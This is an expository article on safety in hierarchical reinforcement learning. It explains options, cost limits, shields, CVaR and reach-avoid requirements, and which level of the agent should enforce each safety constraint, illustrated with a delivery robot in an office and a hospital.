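# Safe options in hierarchical reinforcement learning: constraining sub-policies and checking them separately

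## How a hierarchical agent divides control

Hierarchical reinforcement learning methods train an agent to make decisions on more than one time scale. A high-level policy picks a course of action that lasts many steps, such as crossing a room, and a sub-policy chooses the individual movements. Researchers also call these sub-policies skills, subtasks or behaviours, and the most widely used formal term is *option*. Engineers can attach safety requirements to each option, then train and test the options one at a time. The results may not carry over to the complete agent, because the high-level policy determines where each option starts and what comes after it.

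Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, a probability for each available action. The agent seeks a policy that maximizes the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Delaying a reward by $k$ steps multiplies its weight by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The formal model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the states, the actions, the reward function, the discount factor and the probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

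This objective does not keep the agent safe. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that an agent must try actions to learn what they do, and that penalizing bad actions does not guarantee that the trained agent will avoid them.

### What an option is

A plain MDP has no notion of a course of action that persists. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, supplied one with the option, a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$:

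- The initiation set $I$ contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- The internal policy $\pi$ selects primitive actions, meaning the single-step actions of the underlying MDP, for as long as the option runs.
- The termination condition $\beta$ gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops on arriving there.

After each primitive action moves the environment to a state $s$, the option ends with probability $\beta(s)$; otherwise $\pi$ picks the next action. One of the 1999 examples is an option for opening a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, its termination condition is met when the door is open, and its initiation set contains only states in which there is a door. A primitive action is also an option, one that always ends after one step, so an agent can choose from a list that includes both primitive actions and longer options.

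The initiation set $I$, the set of states from which an option may start, is important for safety. Sutton and colleagues describe a handwritten controller that docks a mobile robot with its battery charger. The controller only has to work where the charger is in sight, so $I$ contains just those states. In all other states $\beta$ equals 1, so the option stops as soon as the robot loses sight of the charger. The option's policy only needs to be defined on $I$. A safety engineer wants a stricter *entry set*, which contains the states from which the option may start and for which its safety check is meant to hold. The definition of an option doesn't require the two sets to be the same. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, their survey of hierarchical methods, that much of the field lets every option start in any state.

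Termination can cause a similar problem. Designers often want an option to give up after a fixed number of steps, say 50. A strict timeout makes $\beta$ depend on elapsed time, so the option no longer meets the Markov definition. Klissarov and colleagues mention a common workaround, which is to let the option stop with constant probability 1/50 at every step. The average duration is the same, but about 13% of runs would last more than 100 steps, which is a problem if someone has tested the option for only 50.

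### One delivery, step by step

A robot that carries parcels around an office building, for example, might have short wheel commands as its primitive actions. Its options might include "cross the corridor", "enter the lift" and "deliver upstairs".

A robot outside the ground-floor post room has a parcel to deliver to the third floor. The high-level policy takes the current state as input and picks "cross the corridor" from the options that can start there. It does not run again until that option stops. The option's internal policy issues one wheel command per time step and steers around a cleaner's trolley. After each command, the termination condition tests whether the robot has reached the lift doors. The robot reaches them after 40 steps, and the option stops. The high-level policy then runs on the new state and picks "enter the lift", which takes 25 steps, most of them spent waiting for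 the doors. Its third choice, "deliver upstairs", covers the ride and the last few metres to the desk. This option takes 35 steps and ends with a reward of 1, bringing the total to 100 primitive actions and three high-level decisions.

In this arrangement, called *call-and-return*, an option keeps control until its own termination condition ends it. (Other arrangements let the high-level policy interrupt an option or blend several.) Sutton and colleagues showed that, under call-and-return, an MDP with a fixed set of options is a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), which is like an MDP except that each decision lasts for a varying time. An SMDP needs, for every state and choice, an expected discounted reward and a joint distribution $p(s', k \mid s, o)$ over the state $s'$ in which option $o$ stops and the number of steps $k$ it takes. The robot's options have both, because the building's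 transition probabilities, together with $\pi$ and $\beta$, determine them completely once the starting state is known, regardless of what happened before the option began.

The duration has to be in there because of discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward on the hundredth step is worth $0.99^{99}$, or about 0.37, at the outset. The high-level policy arrives at the same figure from its three decisions, $0.99^{40} \times 0.99^{25} \times 0.99^{34}$. Had it discounted once per decision, the delivery would appear to be worth 0.98, and a crowded corridor that takes 90 steps would look as good as a clear one that takes 40. The standard learning rule for this setting, SMDP Q-learning, therefore carries the elapsed time in the exponent. When an option that started in $s$ stops in $s'$ after $k$ steps, having collected discounted reward $r$, the estimated value of choosing it changes by

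$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. The gain in speed can be large. In a grid of four connected rooms, Sutton and colleagues gave a planner eight options for walking to the hallways between rooms. With primitive actions, accurate values spread outward from the goal by one cell per round of computation. With the hallway options, every state had an accurate value after two rounds, although the goal sat in a hallway, which favoured the options.

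That compression can hide safety violations. The transition part of an option's model describes where and when the option stops, but not the states it passes through. If the robot clips somebody's ankle at step 12 and still reaches the lift doors at step 40, the high-level transition is the same as for a 40-step run without a collision. The collision shows up in the model only if the designer has added a penalty or cost that accumulates while the option runs.

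The robot's behaviour in a given state also depends on which option is running. Sutton and colleagues note that options for picking up an object and for putting it down may call for different actions in the same intermediate state. A spot in the middle of the corridor may be safe under one option and dangerous under another, so a map of safe and unsafe positions is not enough to judge the composed agent (the high-level policy and its options running together).

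### A list of options or a stream of subgoals

The robot above chooses from a fixed list of options, and in many such systems each option has its own parameters. The other common design has a single low-level network, a *goal-conditioned policy* $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, which takes a goal $g$ as an extra input. The high-level policy outputs this goal rather than choosing an option. For the delivery robot, the goal might be a pair of coordinates to reach within the next 20 steps. The idea goes back to Dayan and Hinton's 1993 feudal reinforcement learning, in which "managers" set subgoals and reward "workers" for achieving them. In HIRO, a 2018 algorithm that Klissarov and colleagues describe, the goal is a displacement from the current state. The low-level policy receives a reward of $-\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert$ at each step, which is highest when the next state is exactly $s_t + g_t$.

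The two designs are formally similar, since every value of $g$ picks out one option, but they differ greatly in how hard they are to check. A list of four options needs four checks, whereas a continuous space of goals contains infinitely many options, so tests can only sample them. A training update meant to improve one goal also changes the network used for all the others. In addition, the high-level policy can choose subgoals that the low level cannot reach in practice. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes high-level policies that learn to place subgoals in safe regions that are impractical to reach, for instance behind an obstacle, so the low level has to find a long detour. Such a subgoal would pass a test that checks only whether its location is safe.

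An agent restricted to a fixed list of skills may have nothing suitable to choose. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of an agent that has a ready-made skill for opening doors but faces a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle.

### Where options come from

The oldest way to get options is to have a programmer write them. The hallway options in the four-room grid were handwritten, and a person can read such an option and see what the programmer intended. The alternative is to train each option on its own subtask with its own reward, such as 1 for reaching the lift doors and 0 otherwise. An algorithm may pick the subtasks. In *skill chaining*, the agent first learns an option that reaches the final goal and estimates the states from which that option reliably succeeds. Those states become the target of the next option, and the agent works backwards until the chain covers the starting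 state. Each initiation set is then a learned estimate of where its option reliably succeeds. This is close to what a safety engineer wants from an entry set, but an option that reliably reaches the lift may still hit someone on the way.

An agent can also learn its options while training on the whole task. In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) derived gradients for training each option's internal policy and termination condition alongside the high-level policy, all to increase the overall reward. The designer chooses the number of options but doesn't specify subgoals. Even so, the options learned in the four-room grid tended to terminate near doorways.

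This method is elegant, but it gives a checker very little to check an option against. An option learned this way has no stated purpose and no *exit set* (the states in which it must finish), and Bacon and colleagues assume that it may start anywhere. According to Klissarov and colleagues, options also often shrink to a single step, or one option takes over and runs for entire episodes. When one option takes over, checking the options separately amounts to checking the whole agent. A penalty on switching helps but adds another number to tune. A later variant by Jain and colleagues aims at safe policies.

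### Cost limits and shields

Reward alone is a poor way to express a safety requirement, since enough reward elsewhere can always buy off a penalty. The usual remedy is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. It adds to the MDP one or more cost functions $c_i(s,a)$, each with a limit $d_i$. The agent maximises expected reward, but only over policies that satisfy

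$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate cumulative limits with an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. The delivery robot is in the same position. Because the limit applies to an expected total, individual deliveries can exceed it. Suppose each collision counts as 1 and the limit is 0.01 per delivery. Ignoring discounting, a robot that hits someone on one delivery in a hundred is within the limit. A requirement that must hold at every step is stricter, and Kushwaha and colleagues note that designers often enforce it through a mechanism outside the learner.

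A shield is a mechanism that restricts an agent's actions while it runs, in training or deployment. Könighofer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shield. One gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other lets the agent choose and then replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. Engineers compute both from a formal model of the environment, and the safety guarantee covers only what that model includes. For example, if a model of an office omits wet floors, the shield will not prevent the agent from skidding on them.

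A softer kind of shield makes risky choices less likely without forbidding them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) multiply the probability of each choice by an estimate of its chance of being safe, then rescale the results. They apply this to whole options because a shield that checks only one step ahead can allow an action whose danger comes later. For example, accelerating towards a green traffic light is safe at that moment but may leave too little room to stop when the light turns red.

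### Why check the parts separately

The argument for checking sub-policies separately comes from engineering, where teams test components against agreed interfaces before assembling them. Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) apply this approach to options in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*. Each sub-policy has entry conditions, exit conditions and a time horizon, and must get from any entry state to some exit state within that horizon with at least a given probability. Their running example is a labyrinth with lava in some rooms. The agent must reach the goal with probability at least 0.95 and never touch the lava, and each sub-policy crosses one room.

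A check on "cross the corridor" has to follow the robot for 40 steps instead of 100, so there are far fewer ways for things to go wrong. The option's network only has to handle corridors, so it can be small, and small networks are easier to analyse exhaustively. Checked options can also be reused. In one experiment, Neary and colleagues used the method to predict correctly that a new arrangement of previously trained sub-policies would meet the requirement in a new task environment, before the agent had taken any steps there.

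Hierarchy alone does not guarantee safety. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a drone's option to "serve hotspot" may still break collision or battery limits, and asks whether a high-level policy can be safe when the low-level controller is unsafe. It can hardly be safe unless it avoids every situation in which the controller fails.

The reverse case, in which every option passes its own check but the composed agent is unsafe, is harder. Suppose that engineers run "cross the corridor" a thousand times, always from a standstill, without a collision. In service, the high-level policy starts the same option as the robot comes out of the lift at full speed, and the robot hits a person at the first doorway because it cannot brake in time. The corridor tests never covered that starting speed, and the check on the previous option required the robot to clear the lift doors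 but set no limit on its speed. Engineers who check options separately therefore need to find the conditions under which those checks establish something about the whole agent.

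## Deciding what must be safe and which level answers for it

Every option in the corridor accident had passed its check, but nobody had made any part of the agent responsible for the robot's speed at the lift doors. Engineers therefore need to write down each safety requirement before training starts and decide whether the options, the high-level policy or both must meet it. That decision depends largely on the requirement's mathematical form. Some requirements split, which means the composed agent meets the whole requirement if every option meets its own part from every state in its entry set. When a requirement doesn't split, even good options don't guarantee that the composed agent meets it.

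Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe seven common forms of safety constraint in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Some limit an average over many runs, while others must hold with probability 1. According to the survey, the second kind usually makes the agent safer but reduces the reward it earns.

### Never entering an unsafe state

Let $U$ be the set of unsafe states. For the delivery robot, these might be all states in which it is touching a person. The requirement is

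$$s_t \notin U \quad \text{for every } t.$$

This requirement can be split into two conditions. Suppose that each option, started anywhere in its entry set, stays out of $U$ until it stops, and that it always stops in the entry set of whichever option the high-level policy picks next. Then the first option keeps the robot safe and leaves it in a state where the second option's check applies, and the same reasoning covers each later option, however many deliveries the robot makes.

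Control engineers use the same reasoning for single steps. A control barrier function measures how far a system is from the edge of a safe set, and if the controller respects a limit on how fast this margin shrinks, the system never leaves the set. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) builds low-level skills this way. Its safety proof assumes that the constraints hold when the system starts, so an option with a barrier function still needs an entry set.

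### Arriving safely, with a given probability

Few learned options come with a proof that they never fail. A more realistic demand is a *reach-avoid requirement*, which is to arrive in a target set $G$ without passing through $U$. With a time limit $T$ and a minimum probability $p$, it reads

$$\Pr\left(\text{for some } t \le T,\ s_t \in G \text{ and } s_k \notin U \text{ for all } k \le t\right) \ge p.$$

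For "cross the corridor", $G$ might contain the states where the robot is at the lift doors and moving slowly, with $T = 50$ and $p = 0.999$.

This requirement can also be split, but the guarantee gets weaker with every call. If each call succeeds with probability at least $p$ from every entry state, and success always puts the robot in the next entry set, then $n$ calls all succeed with probability at least $p^n$. With a 0.1% chance of failure per call, the chance that every call succeeds is 98.0% over 20 calls and about 37% over 1,000, which the robot reaches in 50 days at 20 calls a day. For a 99% chance that all 1,000 succeed, each call could fail only about once in 100,000 times.

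The figure $p^n$ does not assume that failures are independent, because $p$ holds from every entry state regardless of what happened earlier. It can be wrong if 0.1% is only an average over the starting states. A safer calculation then uses Boole's inequality, by which the chance that at least one call fails is no more than the sum of the separate chances. Wachi and colleagues use it to replace a limit on the risk of a whole run with a sum over time steps. For 20 calls the sum is 2.0%, which is close to the 1.98% from the exact product. For 1,000 calls it is 100%, which is no help at all. Either way, someone has to limit the number of calls, and only the high-level policy can do that. (Engineers can also give some options a larger share of the permitted risk than others, and Neary and colleagues choose these shares by optimisation.)

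The probability of staying safe also falls with each step inside a single option. Ascari and colleagues define an option's safety as the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps, assuming that these are independent given the states and actions. If each step is 99.9% safe, a 40-step crossing is only about 96.1% safe. For a given option and starting state, this measure does not depend on the high-level policy, which makes it convenient for checking options separately. However, it covers only the steps within the option, so an option that ends with the robot at full speed, a metre from somebody, could still score close to 1. The option's exit set has to rule out such endings.

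### A limit on accumulated cost

A CMDP limits the expected total cost of a whole run. Without discounting, the constraint is $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$. Suppose $c$ is the battery charge that the robot uses in one step, and $d$ is 90% of a full battery per round. If every option uses 12% on average, each is far below the limit when tested alone, but a round of eight calls uses 96% on average. The options all work as intended, and the fault is that the high-level policy called too many of them.

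One remedy is to give each option a fixed share of the limit. Averages add up, so if a round has at most six calls and each uses no more than 15% of the limit on average from any entry state, the average total is at most 90%. Fixed shares are wasteful, though, because an option that needs 18% in a crowded corridor fails its check even if earlier options used almost none of the limit.

Shares can also change during the run. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019), the policy takes the current budget as an input and outputs the next budget together with its action. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham explain in *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that this is difficult with two learned levels, because the high-level policy would have to set limits that never add up to more than the total, and the low-level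 policy would have to maximize reward under any limit it received. They judged that neither was achievable with existing results in constrained reinforcement learning.

The other remedy is to make the remaining budget part of the state. Wachi and colleagues give the bookkeeping rule. The budget starts at $\eta_0 = d$ and changes after each step according to

$$\eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_c},$$

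where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. The total cost stays within $d$ exactly when no step costs more than the budget remaining at that moment. This turns a limit on a total into a condition on each step, which splits in the same way as "never enter". The unsafe states are now those with a negative budget, and an entry set can include a minimum, such as "start crossing the corridor only with at least 20% charge".

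A tracked budget of this kind is stricter than the original limit because it applies to every run, not just the average. *Saute RL* (2022) uses one to enforce the limit on every run. Since the budget is only the starting value of a state variable, one trained policy can also work with different budgets. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) counts down the units of damage an agent may still suffer. Once the count reaches zero, one more unsafe transition breaks the requirement.

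These extra variables make the options harder to train and check. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) adds the time left in the episode as well as the budget, and *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) allows a separate budget for each type of cost. A robot can usually read its battery charge from a sensor, but if the budget concerns near misses, engineers have to add a counter and check each option at every value the counter can take.

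### A limit on the worst runs

A good average can include a few terrible runs. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) ask whether passengers would be happy to ride in a car that, on average, doesn't crash. Planning only for the worst case is too cautious, since a car that must never crash would never drive.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) lies between the two. It is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. Lu and colleagues define it in two steps. The value at risk, $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)$, is the smallest number that the cost $C$ exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$. The requirement is then

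$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[C \mid C \ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)\right] \le d.$$

This formula is exact for continuous distributions; for discrete ones, CVaR has to be computed directly as the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the probability. Let $C$ be the number of seconds per round that the robot spends within half a metre of somebody. If it spends 10 seconds on 95% of rounds and 200 seconds on the other 5%, the average is 19.5 seconds, which is within a limit of 30, but the CVaR for $\alpha = 0.05$ is 200 seconds.

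The meaning of $\alpha$ also differs between papers. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) limits the CVaR of a robot's cost per episode too, but defines the worst fraction as $1-\alpha$. Anyone who copies $\alpha = 0.05$ into its method from the other paper's will average the worst 95% of runs instead of the worst 5%.

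An option's CVaR depends on the mixture of states from which it starts, which complicates dividing a CVaR limit among options. Majumdar and Pavone note that the CVaR of two costs together is never more than the sum of their separate CVaRs, and they apply this property to a robot's sub-tasks. But an option can meet its limit from every starting state and still exceed it in use. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and an option always costs 40 seconds from one starting state. From another, it costs 100 seconds on 4% of runs and nothing otherwise. The CVaR is 40 from either state. If half of the runs start in each, the worst tenth consists of 2% of runs at 100 seconds and 8% at 40, and the CVaR rises to 52.

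The right measure of risk also changes during a run. If the first leg goes so badly that the round is certain to be among the worst 5%, the average cost of the remaining legs is what matters. If the first leg goes well, only a rare disaster can still put the round in that group. An option trained to avoid its own worst 5% of outcomes may therefore be optimizing the wrong measure.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, study a method that adjusts the risk level after every transition. They prove that its value estimates can be too optimistic, and they give a decision problem in which no single policy is best for all initial risk levels, even if the policy takes the current level as an input. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives an example in which such a method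 predicts a CVaR of 100 for the return (higher is better) when the true value is 0. Godbout and Durand recommend training for one chosen risk level. Keeping the running total in the state avoids the faulty decomposition, but it takes a lot of computation because the total is continuous and can grow without bound.

### Low variance

Some methods limit how much the total return $R$ varies between runs:

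$$\mathrm{Var}(R) \le v.$$

This doesn't split either, because the variance of a sum depends on how its parts vary together:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_1+R_2) = \mathrm{Var}(R_1)+\mathrm{Var}(R_2)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R_1,R_2).$$

If the return is the negative of the delivery time, and the time for each of three legs has a standard deviation of 10 seconds, the total time has a standard deviation of about 17 seconds when the delays are independent. The standard deviation is 30 seconds when the same crowd delays all three legs equally, and testing each option separately cannot distinguish the two cases.

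*Safe Option-Critic* (2018) applies the idea to options that an agent learns while training on the whole task. Its method discourages variance in the temporal-difference error, the gap between the value the agent predicted and what it then observed. The method beat the unmodified algorithm in all three games tested, but it controls variance only for the state and option that start a run.

Low variance is a weak safety requirement. Majumdar and Pavone argue that if one robot never does worse than another under any circumstances, no sensible measure should rate it as riskier. Variance fails this test because a robot that crosses in 20 seconds half the time and 60 seconds otherwise is never slower than one that always takes 60, but its variance is higher. A robot can also have zero variance and still be unsafe, for example if it bumps into the same trolley in the same way on every run.

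### Requirements about order

Suppose that the robot now works in a hospital, where it must never enter the ward after visiting the waste room. Formally,

$$s_t \in \text{Waste} \implies s_k \notin \text{Ward} \quad \text{for all } k > t.$$

"Collect waste" and "deliver to the ward" are both harmless, and each can pass any check applied to it alone. The requirement doesn't belong to any single option, so to enforce it the agent must remember whether the robot has been in the waste room and, in practice, whether anyone has cleaned it since.

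*The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) divides a specification into things that must happen and things that must never happen. In its example, a parent has to buy groceries, pick up a child and go home without driving into a lake. Each errand gets its own option, and every option receives a penalty for the lake during training. The high-level policy chooses the order of errands using a finite-state automaton, a small diagram that records how much of the task is complete. With the penalties already built into the options, the high-level policy can learn a new sequence of errands in 10 to 50 retraining steps.

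The ward rule doesn't fit neatly into this division because it is a prohibition that depends on past events. Araki and colleagues describe a workaround in which a second automaton tracks the state of the prohibition, each option learns how to behave in each of those states, and the agent passes the current state to each option as it starts. The hospital robot needs this workaround only if some other option could take a shortcut through the ward. If only "deliver to the ward" enters the ward, the high-level policy can stop choosing that option.

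Their default settings also show why engineers must decide which requirement takes priority when two conflict. The settings assign a finite penalty to breaking a prohibition and an infinite one to failing the task, so if the only way home goes through the lake, the optimal policy drives into it. Ending each training run at the first violation reverses that priority, but the agent may then leave the task unfinished.

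### Which level should be responsible

A level can be responsible for a requirement if it can act before the harm occurs and has the information the requirement depends on. The options are therefore responsible for fast physical hazards. If the robot issues ten commands a second and moves at one metre per second, it travels four metres during a 40-step option before the high-level policy runs again. If the high-level policy were responsible for preventing collisions, it would have to keep the robot out of nearly every corridor, because somebody might step out of a doorway.

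The high-level policy should enforce budgets and ordering, because both depend on the whole sequence of options. If the options enforce a budget themselves, they can exceed it together, or each must get a fixed share, and whatever an option doesn't use is wasted. If they enforce ordering, every yes-or-no fact that an option has to take into account doubles the number of cases to train and check, so ten facts produce 1,024 cases.

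*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) offers some evidence for dividing the work this way. A learned policy proposes changes to a simulated power grid, and a shield simulates the result and rejects any change that would overload a line. In normal operation, with runs capped at 200 steps, the learned policy kept the grid running for an average of 164 steps alone and 188 with the shield. Random choices filtered for safety lasted 102, so checking each action for immediate danger evidently could not replace planning ahead. However, Malik's policy makes a new proposal at every step, so these results don't show what happens when the upper level has to wait 40 steps for an option to finish.

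Researchers have put cost limits at either level. Lu and colleagues enforce a limit on the whole trip at the upper level, and the lower level only estimates local cost. *Safe and Efficient Operation with Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* leaves planning to the upper level and optimises the constraints at the lower one. In simulations, its agent maintained its performance in scenarios where a non-hierarchical agent did worse once it had to prioritise safety. Both designs are reasonable because some costs build up within a single leg and others only over a whole trip.

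Both levels must enforce some safety requirements. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* trains its high-level policy to choose safe subgoals, but a robot may still accelerate too hard on the way to one. The low-level policy therefore has its own safety term, based on predicted future states.

When two levels share a requirement, both can miss the same case, as happened at the lift doors. Every option that ends there must slow the robot down first, or the robot may arrive too fast for any option to start. The high-level policy must also not start "cross the corridor" above a set speed, because otherwise a newly added option that lacks the speed condition would bring back the original accident.

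The table applies these rules to five requirements for the hospital robot.

| Requirement | Responsible level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never touch a person while moving. | Every option | The danger develops within a few steps, and only the running option can brake in time. |
| Start "cross the corridor" at no more than 0.5 metres per second. | Both | The previous option controls the speed at which it stops, and the high-level policy controls what starts next. |
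| Complete a 20-call shift without a failure, with probability at least 98%. | Both | Each option must keep its failure chance to 0.1% per call, and the high-level policy must keep to 20 calls. |
| In the worst 5% of rounds, use no more than 80% of the battery on average. | High-level policy | All options draw on the same battery, and the worst rounds depend on how their costs combine. The options' tests supply the distribution of charge used. |
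| Never enter the ward after the waste room until someone has cleaned the robot. | High-level policy | The rule depends on which options ran earlier. Any option that could pass through the ward also needs the robot's cleaning status as an input. |

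## Training options under a safety constraint

Every option must meet the requirement never to touch a person while moving, so engineers have to train "cross the corridor" to satisfy it. The obvious method is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision, but it is hard to know how large the penalty should be. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, trained four existing algorithms to steer simulated cars through a bottleneck in a road, with safety penalties at one, five and ten times their normal size. As the penalties grew, the share of cars that reached their destination rose from 9% to 58% and then fell to 18% under one algorithm, and fell from 75% to 72% to 66% under another.

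Researchers have tried several alternatives to a fixed penalty, listed here from weakest to strongest assurance: penalising unpredictable outcomes, limiting the average cost, constraining where an option ends, and limiting every action. The strongest methods also require the most knowledge of the robot and its surroundings.

### Penalising unpredictable outcomes

*Safe Option-Critic*, which dates from 2018, was an early attempt to make learned options safer without specifying what is dangerous. It treats surprise as a warning sign. Suppose that option $\omega$ is running in state $s$, and the agent takes action $a$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$. The temporal-difference error is then

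$$\delta = r + \gamma U(s',\omega) - Q(s,\omega,a).$$

Here $Q(s,\omega,a)$ is the predicted value, and $U(s',\omega)$ is the value of arriving in $s'$ while $\omega$ is running. The option stops there with probability $\beta_\omega(s')$, and the high-level policy then makes a new choice worth $V(s')$, so

$$U(s',\omega) = (1-\beta_\omega(s'))\,Q(s',\omega) + \beta_\omega(s')\,V(s').$$

Once the predictions are accurate, $\delta$ averages zero, and its variance is just the average of $\delta^2$. The method defines *controllability* as the negative of that variance, $C(s,\omega) = -\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]$, and trains the options to maximise

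$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s_0,\omega_0) + \psi\, C(s_0,\omega_0)\right],$$

where $s_0$ and $\omega_0$ are the state and option that start the run and $\psi$ sets the weight on predictability. The gradient of $J$ has one more term than the usual option-critic gradient. This term makes an action in $s_0$ less likely in proportion to $\psi\delta^2$. The rule for learning when to stop stays the same, on the assumption that each option takes care of safety through its choice of actions. That would not have helped at the lift doors, where the trouble was the speed at which an option stopped.

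The first experiment used the grid of four rooms with a patch of ice added. Reaching the goal earned 50, and a step onto the ice earned a random reward between −15 and 15. The ice reward averages zero, the same as ordinary floor, so an agent that maximises expected reward has no reason to avoid it. Its variance is 75, so at the best setting, $\psi = 0.05$, a first step onto the ice lowers the objective by about 3.75. This penalty applies only to the first step of a run, but each run started in a random cell, so over many runs the agent learned to avoid the ice from every side. An agent that always starts in the same cell would not get this benefit. Over 200 trials, the agent's returns varied less with the penalty than without it. In tests, the agent trained with the penalty also favoured the hallway away from the ice, whereas the agent trained without it used both hallways about equally.

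In the cartpole task, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, it learned faster and had steadier returns with a weight of 0.25. The agent then played three Atari games. The table gives the average score over 100 games, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Game | No penalty | Best weight | $\psi = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman | 2,285 (757) | 2,711 (599), at 0.10 | 2,290 (855) |
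| Amidar | 761 (204) | 925 (212), at 0.10 | 459 (108) |
| Q\*bert | 16,881 (6,107) | 17,642 (3,347), at 0.05 | 298 (134) |

At $\psi = 0.25$, the Q\*bert agent was very consistent, but only because it played badly every time. In Amidar, the best-scoring agent was slightly less consistent than the one with no penalty. The objective does not include harm, so it does not limit how often an option causes it.

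The 2021 journal version of *Safe Option-Critic* also tested the approach in a continuous "puddle world" and again found lower variance. In the more recent methods below, the designer must state the requirement explicitly, as a cost or a constraint.

### Limiting the average cost

If engineers can count the harm, they can train an option as a small CMDP with its own cost limit $d$. The standard way to solve one is with a *Lagrange multiplier*, which works like a penalty that adjusts itself. Leaving out discounting, the problem becomes

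$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right] - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] - d\right).$$

Training alternates between two updates. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the option's policy using the reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$. Then the multiplier changes according to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d)\right),$$

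where $\hat{C}$ is the average cost of recent runs and $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose that reaching the lift doors earns 1, the limit is 0.01 collisions per crossing and $\eta = 10$. If the first batch of crossings averages 0.06 collisions, $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.5, so a collision now cancels half the reward for arriving. If the next batch averages 0.03, $\lambda$ rises to 0.7. Once the average drops to 0.005, it starts to come down again, by 0.05 per batch. The engineer chooses a limit in collisions per crossing, which is a meaningful quantity, and the algorithm finds the penalty.

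The multiplier responds only to collisions that have already happened, so some must occur during training. It can also overshoot, because $\lambda$ keeps rising until the average cost is below the limit, and by then the policy may be too cautious. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, list unstable training, slow convergence and sensitivity to settings as known weaknesses of such methods. They compared several learning-based methods, including one with a multiplier, in six simulated navigation tasks, and none could guarantee safety early in training.

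Placing the constraint at the lower level may make it easier to satisfy, which would fit the results of *Safe and Efficient Operation with Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. One plausible reason is that options have closer rewards. An agent that must learn a whole delivery at once may be 100 steps from its reward but close to collisions, so the easiest way to avoid them is to stay still. An agent learning only the option "cross the corridor" earns its reward within 40 steps.

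However, the hierarchy doesn't solve the problem alone. Ahmad and colleagues also trained non-hierarchical policies with fixed penalties in five traffic scenarios, and no cars succeeded in any of them. When they kept the hierarchy but removed their method's hard limits on actions, the success rate was still zero in four scenarios and 14% in the fifth.

Like a CVaR limit, a cost limit for one option depends on the mixture of starting states. Suppose 95% of training crossings begin from a standstill, and 0.2% of these end in a collision. The other 5% begin at full speed, and 16% of these end in a collision. The average is 0.0099 collisions per crossing, just inside the limit of 0.01. If the high-level policy later starts half of its crossings at full speed, the average rises to 0.081, about eight times the limit, although the option has not changed. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving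 standing and moving starts separate limits, each with its own multiplier.

### Constraining where an option ends

An option can stay within a collision limit and still end in a bad state. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) trains options with constraints on where and how soon they end. Its aim is an efficient agent with near-optimal reward rather than a safe one, but a safety engineer could use the same constraints to enforce an exit set.

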